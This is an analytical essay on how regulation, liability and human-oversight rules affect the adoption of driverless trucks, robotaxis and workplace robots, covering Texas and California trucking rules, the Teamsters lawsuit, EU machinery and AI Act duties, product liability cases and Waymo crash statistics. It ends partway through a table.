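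Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving trucks, began regular driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, almost eight years after Texas had allowed it. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat because PACCAR, which had built the trucks, asked for one. The trucks contained prototype parts, though Texas law didn't require an observer. According to Riquelmy, in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*, Aurora has since shown that its system can complete a 1,000-mile driverless trip.

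### The warning-triangle rule

Federal safety rules apply even in permissive states. When a heavy truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver has ten minutes to set out warning devices. The Federal Register (2024) lists the choices as three reflective triangles, at least six fusees (a type of flare) or three liquid-burning flares. According to Land Line, one device goes about 100 feet ahead of the truck and another about 100 feet behind it. A driver can do this in a few minutes, but a truck with nobody on board can't do it.

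A company could send roadside crews instead. At 60 miles an hour a crew can reach a truck ten miles away in ten minutes, so the 240-mile route between Dallas and Houston would need about 12 crews on duty day and night. That would make no sense for a company with ten trucks, though one with several hundred might be able to afford it.

In 2023 Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, to let driverless trucks use flashing beacons mounted on the cab. They also needed an exemption from the rule that a truck's exterior lamps must burn steadily. The agency refused in December 2024 because it had not received enough safety data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, but it left the companies free to apply again.

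The agency then began planning an experiment with 256 drivers to test whether warning devices, including triangles, make a meaningful difference, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA to gauge value of truck roadside warning devices*. It had asked the companies to prove that beacons were safe before it knew how much protection triangles gave. New machines often face this disadvantage, because the existing method rarely has to pass the same test.

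Aurora sued FMCSA and received a warning-device waiver in October 2025, according to CDLLife's *FMCSA advances study*. Overdrive's *Autonomous trucking firms want warning-device waiver extension* (2026) reports that other companies with driverless trucks may use the waiver if they notify the agency in writing. In *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (April 2026), FMCSA invited comments on Aurora's request for a five-year exemption.

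The triangle rule made regular service with driverless commercial trucks riskier and more expensive, but it was not the "de facto ban" that Reason (2026) calls it. The rule applies only after a truck stops, and Aurora had already run trucks without a driver in Texas before it got the waiver. Changing the rule's effect took more than two years and a lawsuit.

### California opens its roads to tests

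California kept self-driving trucks out for about a decade. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits for self-driving cars but not for vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. California was the only state with such a ban, partly because unions objected to the loss of jobs, according to E&E News' *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*.

Unions also wanted a rule requiring a human on board, in case the DMV lifted its ban. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill that would have required a safety driver in every heavy self-driving truck for at least five years. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that existing regulation was sufficient (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023).

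According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*, the agency spent 20 months on new regulations for autonomous vehicles, from August 2024 until their approval on 28 April 2026. The process included a public hearing and three rounds of comment. The regulations took effect in stages after approval, and they allow companies to apply for permits to test heavy autonomous trucks and later to use them commercially.

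In California, a company must test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the test distance for heavy vehicles at 500,000 miles in each phase, ten times the requirement for light vehicles. The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

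The main burden of the mileage requirement is the time it takes. Suppose a test truck covers 100,000 miles a year at $2.50 a mile. Each phase then costs $1.25 million, which is modest for a company developing self-driving trucks. A company with five trucks would need a year for each phase, while one with 50 would need about five weeks. Any credit for miles driven in other states would shorten the wait.

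Aurora and Kodiak AI, another developer, received the first permits in August 2026. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the companies may not test the trucks on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless the trucks are taking a direct route between destinations. Kodiak began testing with a handful of trucks, mostly around its office in Mountain View, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

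### The Teamsters' suit and its job figures

On 5 August, days before the DMV issued those permits, Teamsters California asked a state court to set the regulations aside. The union's main argument is procedural. California agencies must prepare a detailed economic assessment of any regulation whose effects exceed $50 million in its first year. The DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million and skipped the assessment.

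According to Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs*, the complaint describes driverless trucks as a potential threat to the jobs of more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers in California, and says they could also affect a similar number of self-employed drivers of vehicles between 10,001 and 25,999 pounds. Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* combines the two groups into a total of 400,000 or more. In 2023, a Teamsters official put the number of commercial truck drivers in the state at 500,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The future of the $900-billion U.S. trucking industry* (2023).

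These figures are counts of drivers whose work might eventually be exposed, not estimates of how many will lose their jobs or when. A report commissioned by Aurora projects 170,000 self-driving trucks nationwide by 2035, or 15% of the trucking market, according to ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*. If California's 200,000 employed drivers lost work in the same proportion, about 30,000 jobs would be lost by then. The number could be higher, because a driverless truck doesn't need to rest, or lower, because Aurora has a commercial interest in predicting rapid growth.

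The DMV said that the regulations were unlikely to eliminate any jobs in California. This is plausible while every test truck carries a safety driver. But the regulations also permit commercial deployment, where the claim is hard to believe because one of the main reasons to buy a driverless truck is to save the driver's pay.

The union's legal case rests on its estimate of costs, not on the 200,000 jobs. According to Riquelmy, the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year and a total of almost $576 million including indirect costs. Much of this is money that companies would invest in buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. The union is using an estimate of new spending, which includes some new jobs, to obtain a study of the jobs that might disappear.

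A union victory might only delay the trucks, since the DMV could complete the assessment and adopt similar regulations. A change of policy would matter more. Xavier Becerra, a candidate for governor in 2026, promised to reverse the truck regulations if elected, according to Teamsters California (2026). The union also cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles.

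### The federal bill

Congress could settle some of these disputes for the whole country. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion highway and transport bill, would set federal safety requirements for self-driving commercial vehicles and let them use cab-mounted beacons permanently. It would also override at least some state and local rules, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. Vince Fong, a Republican congressman from California, had introduced the truck provisions as a separate bill, the AMERICA DRIVES Act.

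The House transportation committee approved the larger bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In July the committee's chairman said the bill wouldn't reach the House floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek 2026, *Graves*). Congress then extended the existing highway programmes from 30 September to 11 December (Obando 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*).

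By November, attention had moved to the next Congress. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) writes that the committee will have many new members in January, but that the Democrat likely to lead it wants to start from the existing bill. Davis, who writes for the advocacy group Transportation for America, would rather abandon it. Attaching the truck provisions to a highway bill makes them more likely to pass, because Congress has to renew highway funding eventually, but it also means an argument about roads or public transport can delay them.

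### Did the trucks wait for the law?

Texas law allowed driverless trucks almost eight years before developers had made them reliable enough to operate without a driver. In *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (2026), Benjamin Fong identifies fear of a disastrous crash as a second barrier alongside regulation, because a loaded truck at highway speed can do so much damage. Fong thinks better sensors have largely overcome this barrier, but that other unanswered questions could still slow adoption considerably.

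California's rules held back driverless freight, but for much less than the ten years that they barred it. No company ran a regular driverless freight service anywhere in the country until spring 2025. If that service could have started in California on the same day, the state's rules had delayed it by about 20 months as of December 2026. The delay will grow until a company completes both phases of testing and gets a deployment permit.

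Even 20 months may be too high an estimate, since the trucks in Texas soon had observers on board and developers would have faced new roads and new problems in California. On the other hand, they might have finished sooner if they could have tested in California earlier. California's ban on testing probably didn't slow them much, because Texas and Arizona had long highways and good weather for testing.

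The effect on employment has been even smaller. A truck driver in California was unlikely to be replaced in 2018, whatever the law required, because no machine could do the job dependably.

### Why state borders matter more to trucks

A robotaxi company can start in one city that allows its cars and earn money there while it waits for approval in others. Waymo began in Phoenix and, by Benjamin Fong's count, now operates in ten American metropolitan areas. If Minneapolis requires a monitor in every car, Waymo can still run its cars in Phoenix as before.

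A driverless long-distance truck must be legal in every state on its route. An important freight corridor from the Inland Empire, a warehouse region east of Los Angeles, to Fort Worth crosses California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas. If each state independently had an 80% chance of allowing driverless trucks, the chance that all four did would be 41%. Even if all four allowed them, their rules could differ on reporting, permits or the qualifications of remote staff, so a truck might have to meet the strictest version of each requirement.

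The company could put a driver in the cab for the Californian part of the trip, which is about 200 of the roughly 1,350 miles from the Inland Empire to Fort Worth, or 15%. But it would need a place near the border where drivers could get on and off, and a truck that arrived early or late would have to wait for a driver. A Californian rule would preserve some short driving jobs near the border but few of the jobs on the rest of the route.

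This disadvantage matters less in Texas, where a truck can travel hundreds of miles without leaving the state. A company can build a business between Dallas and Houston without permission from any other state. Cities may also try to set their own rules for robotaxis, as Minneapolis did. A federal law would help trucks more than robotaxis because it could open a whole network of routes at once.

### Robots that work near people

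Factory and warehouse robots usually stay on private property, so they don't face different traffic laws at each border. Employers in the United States must keep the workplace safe, but they generally don't need a permit or other prior approval to install a robot. Manufacturers and their customers rely heavily on voluntary safety standards.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the conveyor and any fence. The distinction matters because an arm that is safe when it moves foam blocks may be dangerous when it holds a knife.

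The standard requires the companies that build and install the robot to identify the hazards and reduce them, but it doesn't require a person to stand beside the robot. The companies can keep people out with a fence, make the robot slow down or stop when somebody approaches, or limit its force so that a collision won't injure anyone. A fence takes up floor space, though, and a robot that moves slowly enough to touch people safely may do less work in an hour than the worker it replaces.

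European law is more formal. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer has to:

1. assess the risks and design the machine to reduce them;
2. show that it meets the regulation's safety requirements, often by following a recognised standard;
3. compile technical documents and instructions;
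4. sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

For most machines, the manufacturer does all of this itself. For a few categories, including machines that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, an outside testing organisation, called a notified body, must take part. A robot that uses a neural network to choose how to grip a box may therefore not need outside testing if a conventional circuit stops the robot when somebody comes too close.

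Notified bodies agree fees and timetables with each manufacturer, so there is no standard figure to compare with California's 500,000 miles. The cost also depends on who assembles the equipment. A company that combines an arm, a gripper and a conveyor generally becomes the manufacturer of the finished installation and has to assess it as a whole. Like reprogramming, this assessment is most burdensome for small workshops, which may have to repeat parts of it whenever they change the job.

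The 2006 directive's rules for mobile machinery largely assumed a driver. The new regulation also covers autonomous mobile machines and, where relevant, requires a function that lets a supervisor receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. These changes make it easier to use a machine without a person on board.

### What is missing for legged robots

The usual safety methods don't suit legged and humanoid robots well. Cutting the power to a conventional robot arm normally brings it to a safe stop, with brakes to hold it in place. A humanoid robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so pressing the emergency stop may make it fall on someone nearby.

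In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance. Such a standard has to specify what counts as a safe stop for these machines, how to test for falls, and how much space people need around a robot that might topple while carrying a load.

Humanoid robots can be sold legally in Europe even though there is no dedicated standard for them. A manufacturer can assess the risks and show directly that its robot meets the Machinery Regulation. But it has to develop more of the tests and evidence itself, and a cautious customer may want to wait for a method that other companies have accepted.

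The missing standard accounts for only part of that delay, because engineers first have to find a reliable way to keep a falling robot from hurting someone. In the meantime a warehouse can put a humanoid robot behind a fence, but there it has to compete with wheeled robots and fixed arms that may do the same work for less.

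## Liability and insurance

A robot that meets every safety standard can still injure someone, and its maker or owner may then have to pay. Most such claims are governed by one of two kinds of legal rule, negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, for example that a warehouse skipped a robot's brake inspections. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Manufacturers in Europe and most American states face a form of strict liability for defective products, although the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

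Automation concentrates injury claims on fewer and richer defendants. When a careless driver hits a cyclist, the driver is liable. An employer normally shares that liability, but a company that hires an independent contractor often doesn't. A city with 1,000 self-employed taxi drivers has 1,000 possible defendants, few of whom could pay much beyond their insurance. If one robotaxi company replaces them, it faces every claim. Its cars also run the same software, so a fault revealed in one trial can help injured people in later trials.

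Payouts can therefore rise while accidents become rarer, as in these invented figures:

| Who does the work | Serious accidents per million hours | Payout per accident | Liability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 | $1 million | $1.00 |
| Machine with half as many accidents | 0.5 | $5 million | $2.50 |
| Machine with a fifth as many | 0.2 | $5 million | $1.00 |
| Machine with a tenth as many | 0.1 | $5 million | $0.50 |

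Even if a machine halves accidents, its liability costs $1.50 an hour more than the worker's. That would outweigh the savings from a machine that is otherwise $1 an hour cheaper, but not from the remotely supervised machine in the earlier cost comparison, which saved $10 an hour.

The hourly average understates the problem for a small firm. Suppose the cleaning contractor with 30 machines, each running 4,000 hours a year, averages one serious accident per two million machine hours. It has about a 6% chance of a serious accident in any year, and a $5 million payout could bankrupt it. If an insurer adds 40% to the expected loss for its own costs and profit, the premium comes to $420,000 a year, or $3.50 per machine hour. The chain with 2,000 machines would average four serious accidents a year at the same rate and could budget for them. If insurers refused to cover the machines, the chain could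 still use them, but the contractor would risk the whole business by doing so.

### Does liability slow new technology?

Liability makes new products more expensive to sell, but it rewards research into safer ones. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared these effects among American manufacturers. At the sample average, liability costs raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%, but very high liability costs lowered it. The data are a snapshot of large firms in the 1980s, and other differences between firms could explain part of the link.

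The effect was stronger for research into products than into production processes. A robot is a product to its maker but part of the production process to the factory that buys it. Moderate liability may therefore lead robot makers to design safer robots, but the study is weak evidence on whether factories would buy more or fewer of them.

Liability did far more damage to the medical implant industry. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after a large number of lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and had earned a few thousand dollars from it. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. DuPont and several other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

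Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They compared implant categories, in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants, with other medical device categories, leaving out jaw and breast implants, which had set off the lawsuits. After 1990 implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, although the two groups had followed similar trends before. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused the decline, not a loss of demand for implants.

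Their model shows why a supplier might abandon its customers instead of charging them more. Suppose no customer will pay more than $1 for a unit, and demand falls steadily as the price approaches that limit. A monopolist with no production costs charges 50 cents. If each unit carries 40 cents of expected liability, it charges 70 cents and sells 40% fewer units. Once expected liability exceeds $1 a unit, no price is profitable. A supplier that earns nearly all its money elsewhere, as DuPont did, loses little by leaving.

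In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which shielded suppliers from such lawsuits if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, about twelve years after Vitek's bankruptcy. Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration rather than a precise estimate of the law's effect.

Robot makers could face a similar shortage, because they buy chips, sensors and motors from large companies with many other customers. Galasso and Luo say this might happen in robotics, particularly if start-ups go bankrupt and leave their suppliers as the only defendants worth suing. But a sensor company would be more reluctant to give up a large and growing robot market than DuPont was to give up the implant market. Patents also measure invention rather than use, and the shortage of implants didn't preserve any jobs.

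More ordinary lawsuits seem to do less harm. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that leading medical-device firms introduced fewer new products in categories where lawsuits had occurred, even if nobody had sued the firm itself. The decline didn't spread to other categories, and patenting didn't slow. The lawsuits also appear to have led firms to develop safer devices. A robot maker's situation is closer to this one, and it might delay a launch while continuing its research.

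### Verdicts on car automation

One of the largest verdicts on car automation involved Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires a driver's supervision. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury's decision in August 2025 was the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to the law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*.

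Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and can far exceed the victims' losses. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Three state attorneys general want the appeals court to throw out the award or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Under that limit, Tesla would still owe about $170 million in total.

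Punitive damages are one reason a company may pay far more than a driver for the same crash. The verdict also suggests that having a person at the wheel gives the manufacturer limited protection, since Tesla owed $243 million even though the jury put most of the blame on someone else. Tesla has defended itself successfully against other claims. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that a federal appeals court dismantled a class action accusing the company of misleading customers about its cars' self-driving abilities.

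For companies developing fully driverless cars, compensation may be a small part of the cost of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian, and Uber settled with the victim's family. In 2023 a driverless Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise settled for $8 million to $12 million, according to press reports. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that the two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

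### European law and insurers' exclusions

The European Union is extending strict liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and replaces a directive from 1985. The directive:

- covers software, including AI systems, and defects that arise from later updates under the manufacturer's control;
- lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if it refuses;
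- lets courts presume a defect or its link to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true;
- ends the option for countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect.

The maker of a defective component can also be liable, including a company that supplies only software. The United States, by contrast, limited the liability of companies that supply implant materials in 1998.

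A cleaning contractor that neglects its robots can still be sued for negligence under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. European law has therefore increased the risk for manufacturers more than for the firms that use their machines. This may help small users, because a manufacturer can spread the cost of a rare accident over thousands of robots and include it in the price.

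Insurance for AI users has become less certain. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

Verisk's clauses concern systems that produce content such as text, images or code. They probably would not affect a conventional floor-cleaning robot, but it is less clear whether they would apply to a robot guided by a language model. Other insurers may sell the missing cover separately. A contractor that can't tell whether its policy would cover a $5 million accident has good reason to keep employing human cleaners until an insurer gives a clear answer.

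### Waymo's crash record

Higher payouts matter less if a machine rarely has accidents. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, compared about 50 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas of Arizona, California and Texas between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these.

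| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

At these rates, Waymo's liability per mile would exceed a human driver's only if it paid more than 5.3 times as much per injury crash. Liability also depends on who caused the crash, and the researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. In a crash between two human drivers, one usually bears most of the blame, so the gap in crashes that lead to liability may be wider than the table suggests.

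The study leaves out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Its cars may therefore have spent more time on slow streets, but the researchers had no mileage data by speed limit to check this. In San Francisco, Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower than the human drivers'. The results also can't be extended to Waymo's competitors, because those companies don't publish their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

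About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which partly explains the low injury rate. This makes the comparison less useful for judging how well the cars drive, but no less useful for estimating liability, because an empty car has no passengers to compensate.

Fatal crashes are a more serious gap in the evidence, because they can lead to the largest awards. Waymo's driverless cars had none during the study, but human drivers would have only about one in 50 million miles. The record is therefore too short to estimate how often these cars will have fatal crashes.

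Public attitudes could also keep payouts high. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, an association of state road-safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. If jurors think the same way, a driverless company may pay several times as much as a human driver would for an identical crash.

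### The rising cost of human drivers

Court decisions can raise the cost of human work too. Freight brokers, who match goods with trucking companies, arrange about a third of American freight, according to Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026). On 14 May 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that injured people can sue a broker for negligently hiring an unsafe trucking company, rejecting brokers' argument that a 1994 federal law protected them from such lawsuits. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules freight brokers can be held liable* (2026) notes that two justices warned that litigation and insurance might be expensive for brokers even when they win, as litigation was for DuPont.

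Two months later, a Texas jury awarded $604 million over a 2021 crash in Mississippi, in which a truck ran into stopped traffic, killing its driver and three other people. C.H. Robinson, one of the country's largest brokers, had arranged the shipment with the trucking company Lupus Superior, which held the highest federal safety rating. According to Lockridge (2026), in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*, the victims' lawyers argued that regulators had flagged the trucking company for unsafe driving and that the driver had reported being too sick to continue. C.H. Robinson denies receiving any such report from the driver.

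The jury assigned 45% of the responsibility to the driver, 32% to Lupus Superior and 23% to the broker, C.H. Robinson, according to Art of Procurement. It also found that the driver was in effect working for C.H. Robinson. The victims' lawyers calculate that this raises the broker's share to about 68%, or $411 million. The judge confirmed the verdict in October, and C.H. Robinson (2026) says it is appealing.

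Before the ruling, small trucking companies' limited resources often kept payouts down. Federal law requires them to carry only $750,000 of insurance, a minimum that hasn't changed since 1980, and nearly 90% of them have five trucks or fewer. Victims of a serious crash could therefore go largely uncompensated. Now that victims can also sue a wealthy broker, the potential payouts for human-driven freight are closer to those a driverless truck company would face.

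*A Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (LaPara and Griffin, 2026) reports that brokers have begun to use fewer trucking companies and that insurance premiums have soared for some firms. But the size of the verdict is a poor guide to the average cost. C.H. Robinson reports one serious accident claim for every 500 million miles. If one claim in ten led to a $411 million payment, the cost would be about 8 cents a mile. If one in a hundred did, it would be less than a cent. Insurers have little experience to judge by in deciding which figure is closer.

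Fong argues that safety concerns and a shortage of drivers make driverless trucks more appealing. But drivers at large trucking companies may benefit first from the broker liability ruling. Transport Topics' *Broker Liability Ruling May Be Less Harsh Than Feared* reports a forecast that brokers will prefer large, well-insured companies with established safety practices. A broker that books a driverless truck could also face a negligent-hiring claim, and the operator would have only a short safety record to offer in its defence. The Teamsters (2026), whose California branch is suing over driverless trucks, applauded the ruling.

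### When liability favours the machine

Liability favours the machine when its lower accident rate outweighs its higher payout per accident. In the invented example, if a court ruling raised the payout for a worker's accident from $1 million to $3 million, the worker's liability would rise to $3 an hour, above the $2.50 for the machine with half as many accidents. Liability would then favour the machine, even though its design and accident rate had not changed.

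Evidence from medicine suggests that people who face liability look for technology that reduces it. Galasso and Luo report that, in their earlier study, medical-device patenting fell after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, apparently because doctors had less reason to want safer devices. Those devices mostly helped doctors instead of replacing them, but an employer that pays for its drivers' crashes has a similar reason to want technology that prevents them.

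Employers also pay when workers get hurt. In most American states they must buy insurance that compensates injured workers regardless of fault. If a roofing contractor pays $20 in premiums for every $100 of wages, a robot that replaces a $25-an-hour roofer saves $5 an hour in premiums as well as the wage. Liability therefore gives employers a strong reason to automate work that mainly endangers the worker, but more reason to keep people in jobs where a machine could injure the public, such as driving or caring for patients.

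Even that protection could weaken if courts begin to treat employing people as careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug companies didn't supply radios either. By the same reasoning, a freight company that kept using human drivers after driverless trucks had become clearly safer might be negligent. According to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups in the Tesla appeal want the court to reject a related duty to adopt car features that aren't yet standard. A claim against a freight company for using human drivers would be hard to win today because few companies could hire a driverless truck.

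## Human oversight and record-keeping

Oversight duties last as long as a machine is in use, whereas a company gets a permit before the machine starts work and liability matters mainly after it has hurt someone. Somebody has to watch the machine, keep its records and report its failures. This work makes the machine more expensive, which may preserve some manual jobs, but a driver or cleaner who loses a job is unlikely to be hired for the oversight work.

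The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a detailed example. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules cover AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider is the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

### A week at a parcel depot

Suppose a parcel depot uses software that ranks workers by punctuality and ratings, then gives the best shifts to those at the top. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, classes a scheduler like this as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, requires the depot to tell the workers and their representatives before it starts using the software, but does not give them a veto. The depot must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

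A shift manager might do this job by checking the rota each week for odd results, such as a worker who has lost shifts after a hospital stay, and correcting them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the software so that the manager can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

The depot must keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months. If the software seems to threaten anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, the depot must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the software, so somebody still needs to know how to write a rota by hand.

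IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns small firms that they need to record who reviews the system, what makes that person intervene, who takes over a problem, and what happened when the system went wrong, because an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. The Act doesn't schedule audits for deployers, but they have to cooperate with inspectors, who will probably want to see these records. A depot that substantially modifies the software can become its provider, and then has to document and assess the system itself.

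### Which manual jobs the Act reaches

None of this is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the high-risk standards only that October.

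If a model was on the market before the deadline, providers can also keep selling it without meeting the new rules, as long as they don't significantly change its design. A company that sells scheduling software therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027.

The next table shows how the Commission's examples, the high-risk uses listed in *Annex III* and the product laws listed in *Annex I* (both on artificialintelligenceact.eu) apply to manual work.

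| Use of AI | Does Article 26 apply? |
|---|---|
| Assigning warehouse shifts by punctuality and ratings | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Adjusting ride-hailing drivers' pay by their ratings | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Safety functions in running road traffic or the water supply | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Timing lift doors and detecting obstacles | Yes, from August 2028, if the lift needs outside assessment |
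| Tracking parcels to find labelling mistakes | No |
| Suggesting busy areas that couriers are free to ignore | No |
| Stopping a factory robot when someone comes close | No, machinery law applies |
| Driving a robotaxi | No, vehicle law applies |

The Act mostly regulates software that manages manual workers, not machines that replace them. The full high-risk rules originally covered machinery that needed outside assessment, but the 2026 regulation removed it from their scope. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the requirements that the Commission must write into machinery law by August 2028. They include Article 14, which will require a robot's manufacturer to make oversight possible, but not Article 26, so the AI rules won't oblige the warehouse that buys the robot to appoint an overseer. Ordinary workplace-safety law will still apply.

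Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the 2026 changes are more cosmetic than real and only bought Brussels time. That is fair for the depot's scheduler, since much the same duties will apply to it 16 months later, but less fair for a warehouse that uses robots.

The Act could give employers a small reason to prefer robots. If software directs a worker through an earpiece and tracks the worker's performance, as in the AI-directed labour that Davidson and Hadshar describe, the employer will probably need someone to oversee the software. The employer may not need an overseer for a robot that does the same job.

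### What compliance costs

Cost estimates differ widely, partly because they cover different things. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate that certain high-risk systems would each incur €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment, written before legislators had settled the text, gave lower figures. For an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, it put the provider's costs at €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, and the deployer's at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for staff time spent on oversight.

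At €40 an hour, that last amount pays for 125 to 200 hours a year, or about two and a half to four hours a week. The estimate therefore covers only occasional checks by a person. A full-time overseer would cost €80,000 a year at the same rate.

Providers without a quality-management system face much higher costs. In a study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Large manufacturers probably have such a system already, so this cost falls mainly on start-ups.

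The user's cost per hour depends on what counts as one system. Suppose the same duties did apply to the cleaning contractor with 30 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year for five years. Compliance costs of €40,400 and oversight costs of €8,000 a year per system would add about 13 cents to each machine hour if the fleet counts as one system, or about €4 if each robot counts separately.

Neither amount would cancel the $13 an hour that the machine in the earlier example saved before any rules applied. The higher amount could still keep a cleaner from being replaced by a so-so machine that saved only €3 an hour.

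### The people behind a driverless taxi

Robotaxis provide better data on supervision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each week, the cars drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides.

Covering 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each. If the cars average 15 miles an hour including stops, about 1,590 are on the road at a typical moment.

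| Measure | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
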